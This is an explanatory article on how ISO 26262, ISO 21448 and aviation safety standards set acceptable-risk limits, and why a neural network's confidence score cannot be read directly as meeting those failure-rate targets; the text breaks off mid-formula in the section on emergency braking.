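# Acceptable-Risk Standards and Model Confidence: What ISO 26262 and Its Counterparts Ask of Machine Learning in Cars and Aircraft

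## Risk in safety engineering and confidence in machine learning

Carmakers and aircraft builders work under safety standards, which set out how much risk a product may carry and what evidence its maker must produce. Many of the limits in these standards are rates, such as failures or accidents per hour of operation. Neural networks now do part of the work that the standards govern, mostly perception, which means turning camera, radar or lidar data into an account of what is around the vehicle. Such a network can attach a number between 0 and 1 to each output, which engineers call its confidence. Confidence and the limits both look like probabilities, but they come from disciplines that developed separately and they measure different things, so high confidence does not by itself show that a model meets a strict standard.

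Two examples recur throughout. One is a pedestrian detector, a network that processes each image from a car's forward camera and can trigger the brakes without the driver. If it misses a pedestrian, it does not trigger the brakes. If it detects a pedestrian who isn't there, the car brakes hard on an open road and the driver behind may hit it. The other is a camera system that finds the runway during landing. A network locates the runway's corners in the image, and the system uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway from those points. The output is a set of distances rather than a yes or no, so the size of an error matters. A sideways error of half a metre hardly matters, but an error of thirty metres can wreck the aircraft.

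The main standards and rules for these two cases are:

- ISO 26262, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems malfunction.
- ISO 21448, which ISO (2022) titled *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF for short), covers systems that work as built but not well enough, and foreseeable misuse.
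- ISO/PAS 8800, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related vehicle systems that use AI.
- FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on the systems of large aeroplanes, includes a method for calculating an average probability of failure per flight hour.
- DO-178C governs the development of aircraft software.
- ED-324 will cover aircraft systems that use machine learning. It is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the European working group behind it, gives 31 December 2026 as the target for publication.
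- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had still to answer the public comments in September.

### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO 26262 defines harm narrowly, as physical injury or damage to people's health, according to the *ISO 26262 Definitions* that Ansys provides to users of its safety-analysis software. A hazard is a potential source of harm. If a car brakes hard for no reason on a motorway, the braking is the hazard, and the neck injury of a driver who hits the car from behind is the harm. Whether the hazard leads to harm depends a good deal on luck, because the road behind may be empty or the following driver may react quickly. ISO 26262 therefore treats the hazard, the scenario in which it can do damage and the failure to regain control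 as separate contributions to an injury.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for people who assure autonomous systems, defines it as the product of the two, while ISO defines it only as a "combination". A moving car always carries some risk, even after all safety measures are in place. FAME's *Residual risk* (2024), an entry in a taxonomy of automated-driving terms, uses the term residual risk for what remains, citing ISO 26262.

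Safety in these standards means the absence of *unreasonable* risk, not of all risk. ISO calls a risk unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". That definition contains no number, so any numerical limit has to come from the acceptance criterion, which is the level of residual risk that somebody chooses to count as reasonable. ISO's examples include a maximum number of incidents per hour and a rate of one accident per so many kilometres, which a maker might derive from traffic statistics. ISO also allows criteria without numbers.

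All of this applies to a whole car or aircraft. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, call it a frequent misconception among machine-learning researchers that a technique could "make a neural network safe". Engineers begin with the hazards of the complete vehicle, turn them into safety goals, design an architecture to meet those goals, and only much later derive a requirement for the network. The same pedestrian detector might be good enough in a car whose radar can also trigger the brakes but fall far short in a car without such radar.

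### Three causes of bad braking

A random failure is a hardware failure that occurs unpredictably but follows a statistical pattern. For example, a solder joint in the brake controller might crack after six winters, so that the car does not slow when it should. Nobody can tell in advance which car will fail this way, but across a large fleet such cracks occur at a fairly predictable rate. Engineers state this rate in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours.

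A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or manufacture, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Suppose a programmer stores the car's speed in a variable that is too small for it, so that every car with that software computes the wrong brake pressure whenever it exceeds 130 km/h. One could count these errors across the fleet, but Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that this would make little sense, since an engineer who has found a reproducible error has no excuse not to fix it. Standards therefore mostly prescribe a development process, with stricter testing for more critical functions, rather than set an error rate.

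A functional insufficiency is a limit of a function that its makers built correctly. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The hardware is intact and the code runs as written, but the system doesn't recognise objects well enough to handle that sign in that place. ISO calls the circumstances that expose such a weakness a triggering condition. It also counts gaps in the specification as functional insufficiencies, such as an unusual road sign that nobody thought to include.

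ISO assigns the insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448, though it concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. It keeps the two separate because ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it, so the standard doesn't help when the intended function is itself unsafe. Aravantinos and Schlicht, by contrast, argue that a deep network shows a form of random failure even though it is software. Moving a pedestrian slightly in the image may change the network's output for reasons engineers cannot trace, much as they cannot trace the atoms in a failing chip.

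The comparison with hardware is useful but limited. An ordinary network makes exactly the same mistake whenever it is given exactly the same image, so its failure rate depends on both the network and the images it receives on the road. Moving the car to a city with different weather and clothing can therefore change the rate even if the software stays the same. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, concludes that any measured failure rate for such a system is only an approximation, because it depends on how often triggering conditions occur in the world, and nobody knows that distribution completely.

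### Where a model's confidence comes from

A classifier is a model that assigns its input to one of several classes. Its last layer produces one raw score for each class, and these scores (logits) can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into something that looks like a set of probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so that for class $c$ with score $a_c$

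$$v_c = \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives an image patch scores of 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "car". The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by that sum gives softmax probabilities of roughly 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The largest probability usually serves as the model's confidence, which here is 94% for "pedestrian". Doubling all three scores leaves the ranking and the answer unchanged but raises the confidence to 99.7%. Two networks can therefore give the same answer for every image with very different confidence.

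Softmax outputs also sum to one for any input. If the patch shows a plastic bag, the three classes still share all the probability, because the formula has no option for "none of these".

Training makes the problem worse because it tends to make networks overconfident. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that the labels in the training data put all the probability on the correct class, so an image of a pedestrian is labelled 100% pedestrian and 0% anything else. Training pushes the network's outputs towards these extreme values, even where a human observer would hesitate.

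A detector's task is harder than a classifier's because it must find objects as well as name them. It proposes many candidate boxes in the image and gives each a class and a confidence score. In some designs, the score is the probability that the box contains any object, multiplied by the probability of the class. Software then discards boxes that score below a threshold and merges boxes that overlap on the same object. The score usually reflects what is in the box, not how accurately the box is positioned, which matters if the car must determine whether someone is on the kerb or in the lane. A pedestrian for whom the network proposes no box also gets no score, so the most dangerous error a detector can make may produce no low score for anyone to notice.

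The runway camera outputs distances, so confidence has to take another form, such as a 95% probability that the aircraft is between 2 and 6 metres left of the centreline.

These numbers can be trusted only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the observed frequency. If a detector scores a thousand boxes at about 0.9 and about 900 of them contain a pedestrian, it is calibrated at that level; if only 700 do, it is overconfident. Counting these boxes requires a definition of a correct detection, such as a tolerance on the position. Calibration can be checked only over a group of outputs, not for a single one, and a well-calibrated model is not necessarily a good one. If 30% of all candidate boxes contain a pedestrian, a model that gives every box a confidence of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to brake.

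Low confidence can have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the world and the sensors. A pedestrian may be half hidden behind a van or so far away that they fill only a few pixels, or it may be unclear whether they will step off the kerb. More training images would not help, because the input lacks the necessary information. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model and its training. A network may fail on someone in a carnival costume, even in full view and good light, because it has never processed anything similar. More images of costumes would help. At a runway, ground fog causes aleatoric uncertainty, while airport markings unlike any in the training set cause epistemic uncertainty. A single softmax value does not show which kind is present. It may even be high when the uncertainty is epistemic, since a network can assign 99% to an input unlike anything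 in its training data.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

In this field, "confidence" can mean a model's score, such as the 0.94 on a detection box, but it can also mean the statistical confidence level of a test. Suppose a test team drives for 3,000 hours and records no dangerous failure of the pedestrian detector. Under some assumptions about how failures occur over time, the team may state at a 95% confidence level that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 hours. The 95% describes the strength of the test. If the true rate were one in 1,000 hours or higher, 3,000 hours without a failure would happen no more than about 5% of the time. The 95% does not describe any particular pedestrian or image, and the team could report it for a detector that outputs no probabilities.

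Assurance confidence is how strongly the evidence as a whole justifies the claim that the system is safe. The University of York defines assurance as "justified confidence in a property". If the team drove all 3,000 hours in one city in summer, the arithmetic behind the 95% is still correct, but the case for safety on winter roads is weak, and redoing the calculation will not strengthen it.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses a pedestrian-recognition network as an example. One weak point it identifies is that nobody has fully defined what counts as a pedestrian, so nobody can show that the test data cover them all. It suggests, among other remedies, a simpler requirement to detect every obstacle, human or not. Researchers have also tried to express assurance confidence as a number, using Bayesian inference and other methods. The paper objects, rightly,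 it seems, that such a calculation needs a trustworthy value for each step of the safety argument, and those values rest on somebody's judgement.

A detector's confidence scores, its road-test result and the strength of that result as evidence can vary independently. A detector that outputs 0.99 on everything may fail its road test, while one with low scores may pass if the rest of the car uses those scores well. Either result may be weak evidence if the test roads don't represent the roads where the car will be used.

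### Events per hour and probability per output

Even a perfectly calibrated model confidence is a probability for a single output, while a safety limit is a rate of failure over time. For example, a limit of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or $10^{-8}$ per hour, allows one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous operation. Aviation has a stricter limit. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives one in a billion hours as the maximum for each failure condition that can cause a fatal accident. If a perfectly calibrated pedestrian detector reports 99% confidence, that output has a 1% chance of being wrong. To compare this with an hourly limit, we would also need to know how many outputs the detector produces per hour and how many of them matter for safety.

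At ten images a second, the detector processes 36,000 images an hour. If it gave one answer per image, each with a calibrated confidence of 99%, about 360 answers an hour would be wrong. That is 36 billion times the limit of $10^{-8}$ per hour. One might conclude from this crude conversion that neural networks can never be used in a car's braking system.

An error rate per image cannot be converted directly into an accident rate. Most images contain nobody in the car's path, and a pedestrian missed in one image may be detected in the next, a tenth of a second later, with plenty of road left. But errors in successive images are not independent. If low sun, for example, hides a pedestrian in one image, it will probably hide them in the next twenty, so multiplying the small error probabilities together greatly underestimates the risk. The better unit is the encounter, one occasion on which the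 model must be right, such as one pedestrian entering the vehicle's path. To estimate accidents per hour, an engineer needs to know how often encounters occur, how often the model fails through a whole encounter, and how often the driver, the radar or the pedestrian prevents the collision anyway.

The detector's confidence and the risk of a collision also concern different errors. When the detector gives a box 99%, the remaining 1% is the chance that no pedestrian is there and the car would brake for nothing. The chance of hitting someone depends on the pedestrians whom the detector scored low or did not score at all, so it cannot be determined from the confidence scores of the boxes that did appear.

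The runway camera also has a units problem. It works for perhaps the last few minutes of a flight, while the limit is an average over flight hours. If flights last two hours on average, a limit of one in a billion per flight hour allows two in a billion per landing, regardless of how many thousand images the camera takes during the descent.

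## How ISO 26262 sets acceptable risk and where its failure rates apply

The strictest grade in ISO 26262 carries a limit of $10^{-8}$ dangerous hardware failures per hour. This limit covers only random hardware failures, so it is not an error rate for the whole car or its neural networks. Engineers assign the grade without estimating any failure rate.

### From a hazard to an ASIL

The grade is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least strict, to D. Engineers assign it early in a project, during hazard analysis and risk assessment. They list the ways in which the vehicle could misbehave, such as losing its brakes or braking for no reason, and pair each hazard with the driving situations in which it could injure someone. They then rate each pair on three scales:

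| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredibly unlikely | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Most drivers could prevent the injury |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
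| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure is how often the car is in the situation, for example driving at speed, not how often the fault occurs. In effect, the engineers assume the fault has happened and ask how bad that would be.

A table in the standard turns the three classes into an ASIL. For S3, the worst injuries, it reads:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
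| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

If none of the class numbers is zero, their sum determines the grade in the table: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM (quality management), which means that ordinary quality control is enough.

Losing all braking at speed may kill people (S3), cars spend much of their time at speed (E4), and a driver without brakes can do little (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D. If only the rear brakes fail, the front brakes still slow the car, and engineers commonly rate that hazard one grade lower, at ASIL C.

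The pedestrian detector's ASIL depends heavily on the rest of the car. Suppose engineers rate a failure to brake for a pedestrian as S3 and E3. With an attentive driver, who should be braking anyway, they might choose C1, which gives ASIL A. In a driverless car nobody can step in, so the same failure rates C3 and gets ASIL C. The class definitions also leave room for judgement, so two carmakers may grade the same hazard differently.

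For each hazard, engineers write a safety goal, such as "the car must not lose its brakes". The goal has the same ASIL as the hazard, and so do the requirements for individual components that engineers derive from it. They may lower a component's ASIL if an independent component can do the same job. For example, two headlights that each meet ASIL A can together meet ASIL B, as long as no single fault puts out both.

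### The hardware numbers

The ASIL determines which of the standard's requirements apply, according to the introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018). Part 5 covers hardware, and some of its requirements are numerical. The best known is the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), which estimates how often such failures will violate a safety goal. The 2018 edition expresses it as an average probability of failure per hour over the system's operational lifetime. Reliability engineers had not commonly used this metric, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018). For ASIL D, the PMHF should be below $10^{-8}$ per hour, or 10 FIT. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, that limit allows fewer than four violations a year across the fleet.

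Two further metrics concern the design of the hardware. A single-point fault violates the safety goal on its own. A latent fault stays hidden and does harm only when a second fault joins it, as when a backup brake circuit has been dead for two years and the main circuit then fails. Let $\lambda$ be the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, $\lambda_S$ the rate of faults that violate the goal on their own (including those that slip past a safety mechanism) and $\lambda_L$ the rate of latent faults. Then

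$$\text{single-point fault metric} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_S}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{latent fault metric} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_L}{\lambda - \lambda_S}$$

The targets rise with the ASIL. *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, a set of engineering notes, lists those for latent faults.

| ASIL | Dangerous random hardware failures per hour | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
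| A | No target | No target | No target |
| B | Below $10^{-7}$ (recommended) | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| C | Below $10^{-7}$ | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| D | Below $10^{-8}$ | At least 99% | At least 90% |

If a brake controller's parts fail at a combined rate of 500 FIT, ASIL D allows at most 1% of that, or 5 FIT, to come from single-point faults, which violate the safety goal on their own. Of the remaining 495 FIT, at most 49.5 may be latent. The single-point faults can use up half of the 10 FIT limit, but the latent ones add very little, because a second part has to fail while the first fault is still hidden. Over a life of 10,000 hours, the chance that a latent fault is present is about 1 in 4,000 on average, so even if every other fault could combine with it to violate the safety goal, such pairs would add only about 0.1 FIT.

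Even for hardware, engineers can comply without using the $10^{-8}$ figure. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, from In Compliance, describes the targets as ones the standard proposes and notes that engineers may instead use a method based on failure rate classes.

### Software gets methods instead of a rate

Part 6 covers software and sets no failure rate at any ASIL. It lists development and test methods and marks each one, for each ASIL, as highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or neither (o). *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives error handling as an example. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended mechanism is graceful degradation, in which the system falls back to a reduced function. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended.

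Testing also gets stricter from ASIL A to ASIL D. For ASIL A the standard highly recommends statement coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run. For ASIL D it highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), where the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the code brakes if there is a pedestrian ahead and the car is moving. One test with both conditions true runs the braking code, which is enough for statement coverage. MC/DC takes two more tests, one with the car moving but no pedestrian ahead, and one with a pedestrian ahead but the car at a standstill.

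Software has no such rate partly because engineers should fix a reproducible error instead of counting it, and partly because software does not wear out. Each of a million brake controllers has its own solder joints, so their failures add up to a stable average, but a million copies of one program all contain the same bugs. A bug that computes the wrong brake pressure above 130 km/h will never show up in a city taxi but may show up daily on a German motorway, so its "rate" depends mostly on how people drive. Aviation treats software in much the same way.

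### From ASIL D to a confidence of 99.999999%

With these rules in view, one can lay out the argument that seems to lead from ISO 26262 to a required model confidence:

1. Emergency braking for pedestrians is an ASIL D function.
2. ASIL D means fewer than $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour.
3. A wrong output from the network is a dangerous failure.
4. So the network needs a confidence of at least $1 - 10^{-8}$, or 99.999999%.

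The first premise may be true of some cars, but it is imprecise, because an ASIL belongs to a safety goal and one function can have several goals with different grades. In a dissertation on fully electromechanical brakes, for instance, Schrade concludes that the system must guarantee *low* decelerations with ASIL D, which is a narrower claim than "the brakes are ASIL D". The pedestrian detector has at least two goals: to avoid missing people and to avoid braking unnecessarily. Even where a goal is ASIL D, the network need not inherit the full grade if an independent radar can do the same job.

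The second premise is wrong because the failure-rate limit is a consequence of an ASIL D rating, not its definition. A hazard is rated ASIL D when it scores 10 in the table. ISO 26262 then sets a limit of $10^{-8}$ for random hardware failures and calls for MC/DC and the other methods for software. It does not combine hardware and software into a total rate of dangerous failures. The confusion is understandable because IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO adapted ISO 26262, does set target failure rates for its own integrity levels, and commercial publications often print the two sets of levels side by side.

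The third premise fails because the same wrong output can have different causes, which fall under different rules. Imagine that the detector misses a pedestrian in plain view:

- If a stray particle has flipped a bit in the memory that holds the network's weights, this is a random hardware failure. It counts towards the $10^{-8}$.
- If a programmer has swapped the red and blue channels of the image, this is a systematic failure, and Part 6 applies.
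- If everything works as built and the network simply does not recognise a person in that coat, neither set of rules covers the miss. The scope of Part 5 states that it "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken.

A model's confidence is mostly about the last kind of error, a functional insufficiency, which ISO leaves to ISO 21448.

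Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because premise 2 is about failures per hour and the conclusion is about errors per output. The detector processes 36,000 images an hour, so if every wrong image counted as a dangerous failure, it would need an error probability of about $3 \times 10^{-13}$ per image. If we count encounters instead and assume one every ten hours, the same limit allows an error probability of $10^{-7}$ per encounter. Neither figure is $10^{-8}$, and they differ from each other by a factor of about 360,000.

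Finally, the argument treats a network's reported confidence as if it were the probability of being right. Multiplying the raw scores in the earlier softmax example by 6.2 would raise the reported confidence from 94% to above 99.999999%, so the network would pass the supposed test while making the same mistakes as before.

The hardware target applies to the computer that runs the network. An engineer has to calculate how often the computer's chips will fail dangerously, as for any other brake controller, but this calculation does not include the network's accuracy.

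### Do networks fail at random?

Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that deep networks show a form of random failure. Their argument could still support the third premise, because if network errors behave like hardware failures, perhaps the hardware targets should cover them.

They treat randomness as a gap in the engineer's knowledge, and argue that this gap exists for a neural network as much as for a chip. A conventional program is different because someone can read its rules and find out why it failed.

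They are right about this much, and another point supports them. Engineers often cannot fix a single error in a network as they would a bug in ordinary software. They can add similar images and retrain the network, but Salay and colleagues note that retraining can produce a model with a quite different internal structure, which may get some images wrong that the old model got right. If errors will remain, it is reasonable to measure how often they occur.

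But hardware calculations also rely on failures being independent, an assumption that doesn't hold for copies of the same neural network. If each of two chips has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a drive and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million, which is why redundancy works so well for hardware. Two copies of the same network that process the same image will both miss a pedestrian or both detect them, so the second copy adds no protection against such a miss. Cars in a fleet can also fail together, because low sun at a certain crossing may affect every car that passes with the same software, whereas a cracked solder joint affects only one.

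Even if the analogy justifies measuring an error rate for a network, somebody would still have to decide what rate is acceptable, because the figures in Part 5 are for hardware. Aravantinos and Schlicht borrow from Part 5 the idea of a diagnostic, a check that detects a fault during operation, but they do not propose holding networks to $10^{-8}$. They suggest using a network's uncertainty as that check and measuring the share of faults it catches. They consider the exact value of the uncertainty unimportant for this purpose, since a fault is either present or absent and all that matters is whether the value crosses a threshold.

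### Applying the software rules to a network

In 2017, Salay and colleagues tested whether the software rules in the standard's first edition, from 2011, could cover a network if the failure rates do not. They found that machine learning caused problems in hazard analysis and in software development.

ISO 26262's definition of a hazard covers only malfunctions, but a driver who trusts the automation too much and stops watching the road may be in danger even though nothing has malfunctioned. For hazard analysis, Salay and colleagues recommended a broader definition that would include such interactions between driver and automation.

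A deeper problem was that the software rules assume engineers write a complete specification and then check each stage of the work against it. A network learns from a set of examples, which is always incomplete. A complete specification may not even be possible, since nobody can state in rules exactly what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and colleagues therefore suggested partial specifications, such as a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, which could filter out some false detections. They doubted that better training data alone could bring the error rate low enough for a high ASIL, and recommended adding protection around the network, such as a second recogniser with a different model and different training data. They also advised against letting one network run the whole chain from camera to steering, because the standard relies on separate components that people can examine.

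They then went through the 75 software methods in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual units of code. About 40% of these made no sense for a network. One, for example, forbids using the same variable name twice, but a trained model has no variable names in that sense. Other methods carried over well, such as testing how a network copes with faults by breaking its connections or changing its weights at random. But most of the highly recommended methods that carried over directly were for the lower ASILs.

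Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, followed up on the methods for ASIL D. The standard highly recommends 27 of the 34 methods at that level, and seven of these needed adapting. They interviewed only two functional safety experts about how to adapt them. Both experts advised moving the requirements from the finished network to its training and design, and testing how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Henriksson and colleagues considered branch coverage irrelevant to a network, which seems correct. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph can run nearly all of its code. Full coverage would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the network detects pedestrians.

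These findings are now partly out of date, because ISO has since revised the standard once and is revising it again. The current edition of the software rules is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), which ISO confirmed in 2024. ISO also published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* in 2024, which includes an analysis of the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning.

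The third edition of ISO 26262 is now in draft. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the new Part 5, which keeps the hardware metrics and the evaluation of random hardware failures. The draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes, went to ballot the same day, and its scope still excludes nominal performance. Early in the drafting, UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would adapt Part 6 to machine learning and add guidance on training data, with publication in 2027. It mentioned no failure rate for neural networks.

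ISO may use a separate series to deal with errors that neural networks make even when they are working properly. In March 2026 it registered a proposal for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which would address vehicle-level risk "due to AI errors". Work on a technical report began in June. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

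## How newer road standards set targets for performance errors

ISO 21448 covers the errors that a detector makes even when it works as built, but sets no universal limit on them. Each maker has to choose an acceptance criterion, justify it and show that the vehicle meets it.

### From hazard to release

The work begins with the specification, including a search for gaps in it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) points out that ISO 26262 covers potholes only if the specification already requires the car to adapt to them.

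Engineers then list hazardous behaviours, meaning things the whole vehicle might do that could cause harm. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard's steps to automatic emergency braking. One hazardous behaviour is phantom braking, where the car brakes hard with nothing ahead. Engineers may drop a behaviour from the analysis if each hazard it creates is either harmless or controllable in general. Phantom braking stays in because a driver close behind may be unable to stop and the collision may injure someone.

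For each behaviour that stays in the analysis, engineers set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of injuries per million kilometres. They also search for the functional insufficiencies that could cause the behaviour and the triggering conditions that could expose them. For example, the detector might mistake flat pictures for people, and the triggering condition might be a life-size photograph of a runner on the back of a bus. If the risk looks too high, the engineers change the design, perhaps so that the car brakes hard only when the radar confirms the object, and repeat the analysis.

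Once the design looks good enough, developers choose validation targets, because a criterion of one injury per 20 million kilometres does not specify how far a test team should drive or when it can stop. A validation target might, for example, require 600,000 kilometres without phantom braking.

The tests have to cover both known and unknown scenarios. The engineers know about the bus, so they can park one on a test track and drive towards it. They can't stage a scenario nobody on the team has thought of, so they look for those by driving on real roads and running test fleets for long periods. The acceptance criterion applies to every scenario the car can reasonably be expected to meet in its lifetime, so a car may pass every test on the engineers' list and still fail the criterion.

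Finally, the engineers review the evidence and recommend for or against release. After release, the maker has to monitor cars in the field and check, among other things, whether its estimate of the residual risk was right.

### Four ways to choose the limit

ISO 21448 lists four principles from which a maker may derive an acceptance criterion, and it permits others. To see how far their limits can differ, consider an example from Werling and colleagues, whose paper describes the safety framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system. At Level 3 the car drives itself in limited conditions, in this case motorway traffic jams, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. For their example they assume that human drivers in such jams cause 10 deaths, 140 severe injuries and 750 slight injuries in a billion hours. These figures are invented, as are the others in this list:

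- Positive risk balance requires the system to cause less harm than human drivers, so the limit is $10^{-8}$ deaths per hour. Werling and colleagues also apply the test to severe or fatal injuries ($1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour) and to injuries of any kind ($9 \times 10^{-7}$), and they tighten each limit by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, the limit for deaths becomes $5 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour.
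- GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to match a comparable one already in service. If an older traffic-jam system has caused 4 deaths in a billion hours, the limit for the new one is $4 \times 10^{-9}$.
- MEM (minimum endogenous mortality) starts from the death rate of the healthiest age group, usually older children. Suppose this rate is 2 in 10,000 a year and a new technology may add 5% to it, or one death per 100,000 people a year. For someone who spends 100 hours a year in traffic jams, this works out at $10^{-7}$ per hour, ten times the human drivers' rate.
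- ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) has no fixed limit. The maker must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost far more than it is worth. If the system causes $10^{-8}$ deaths per hour and each car spends 1,000 hours in jams over its life, a measure that halves the risk prevents one death per 200,000 cars. At €3 million per death prevented, that is worth €15 a car. The maker would have to add a €5 software check that did this, but probably not a €200 radar.

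The MEM limit is 25 times the GAMAB limit for the same car on the same road. MEM is the loosest here because people spend little time in jams and jams are already fairly safe. The order might be different for a city taxi.

Even within one principle, the target depends heavily on the benchmark. Koopman (2023), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2019, a figure that includes drunk drivers and speeders. Alcohol played a part in 28% of fatal accidents. If drunk drivers account for only a small share of the miles, the rate for everyone else is about 0.8, a noticeably stricter limit. Koopman (2024) adds that deaths per mile vary by a factor of 3.4 between US states, and that the average US car is about 12 years old and lacks newer safety features. A maker who compares a new automated car with the average driver in the average car therefore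 has an easier target than one who compares it with an attentive driver in a new car.

The type of service matters too. DGITM (2022), part of the French transport ministry, calculated accident rates as benchmarks for automated transport, and the rates for some categories of service differ by a factor of seven or more. The ETSC, a European road safety council, warned that makers of automated parking systems could end up with too weak a criterion if they used decades-old national data covering several kinds of vehicle.

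### When the average falls but some people are worse off

Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, 20 of them pedestrians. Automated cars replace them and kill 70 people a year, 35 of them pedestrians. Total deaths have fallen by 30%, so the risk balance is positive, but 75% more pedestrians die.

Koopman and Widen raise this as one of their objections to judging automated cars by their net effect in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. The shift in risk can be unintended. A car whose detector was trained on few images of wheelchairs may brake late for people who use them, while its better lane keeping saves many more people inside cars. Koopman mentions children, disabled pedestrians and cyclists, and argues that a maker should avoid increasing any group's risk. Koopman also points out that good statistics are no defence against a charge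 of negligence. If a robotaxi hits someone whom a careful driver would have avoided, its record over the previous million miles does not excuse how it drove on that occasion.

A defender of positive risk balance can reply that the maker could apply the test separately to pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants instead of using a single average. European guidance already takes a similar approach to scenarios. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) notes that estimating the residual risk for each one lets the approval authority find the worst and make sure the maker takes further measures. The German ethics commission that called for a positive balance of risks in 2017 also wanted to minimise the risk to vulnerable road users, as Koopman and Widen acknowledge.

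The reply seems right in principle, but it requires much more evidence. If a group suffers 1% of the collisions, estimating its risk from road tests as precisely as the overall risk takes roughly 100 times the driving. A manufacturer might manage this for pedestrians as a whole but hardly for wheelchair users, so it would have to rely on staged tests for them. Testing also cannot settle the moral question of whether 30 fewer deaths overall could justify 15 more among pedestrians. Koopman would say no, while someone who cares only about the total would say yes.

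### The emergency-braking example

An annex to ISO 21448 gives a numerical example for emergency braking, which Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct. The example covers phantom braking, not missed pedestrians, and its benchmark is the rate of rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this benchmark as a positive risk balance, since a system meant to prevent rear-end collisions should not cause more of them than it could prevent.

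The benchmark distance is the total distance that vehicles drive in a year divided by the number of rear-end collisions. The standard suggests using a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions, which makes the limit stricter. Engineers can then apply a safety factor and a correction for collisions in which the human driver in front had good reason to brake.

Suppose a country's vehicles drive 600 billion kilometres a year and have 60,000 rear-end collisions that injure someone, or one per 10 million kilometres. With a safety factor of 2, the acceptance criterion $A$ is one injury collision per 20 million kilometres, or $5 \times 10^{-8}$ per kilometre.

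The simplest approach is to treat every phantom braking as if it injured someone and allow only one per 20 million kilometres. This is very cautious, because the road behind is often empty and most drivers who are behind will stop in time. The standard therefore allows engineers to split the accepted rate of harm into factors:

$$A = P(\text{severe} \mid \text{uncontrolled}) \times P(\text{uncontrolled} \mid \text{exposed}) \times P(\text{exposed} \mid \text{behaviour}) \times R$$

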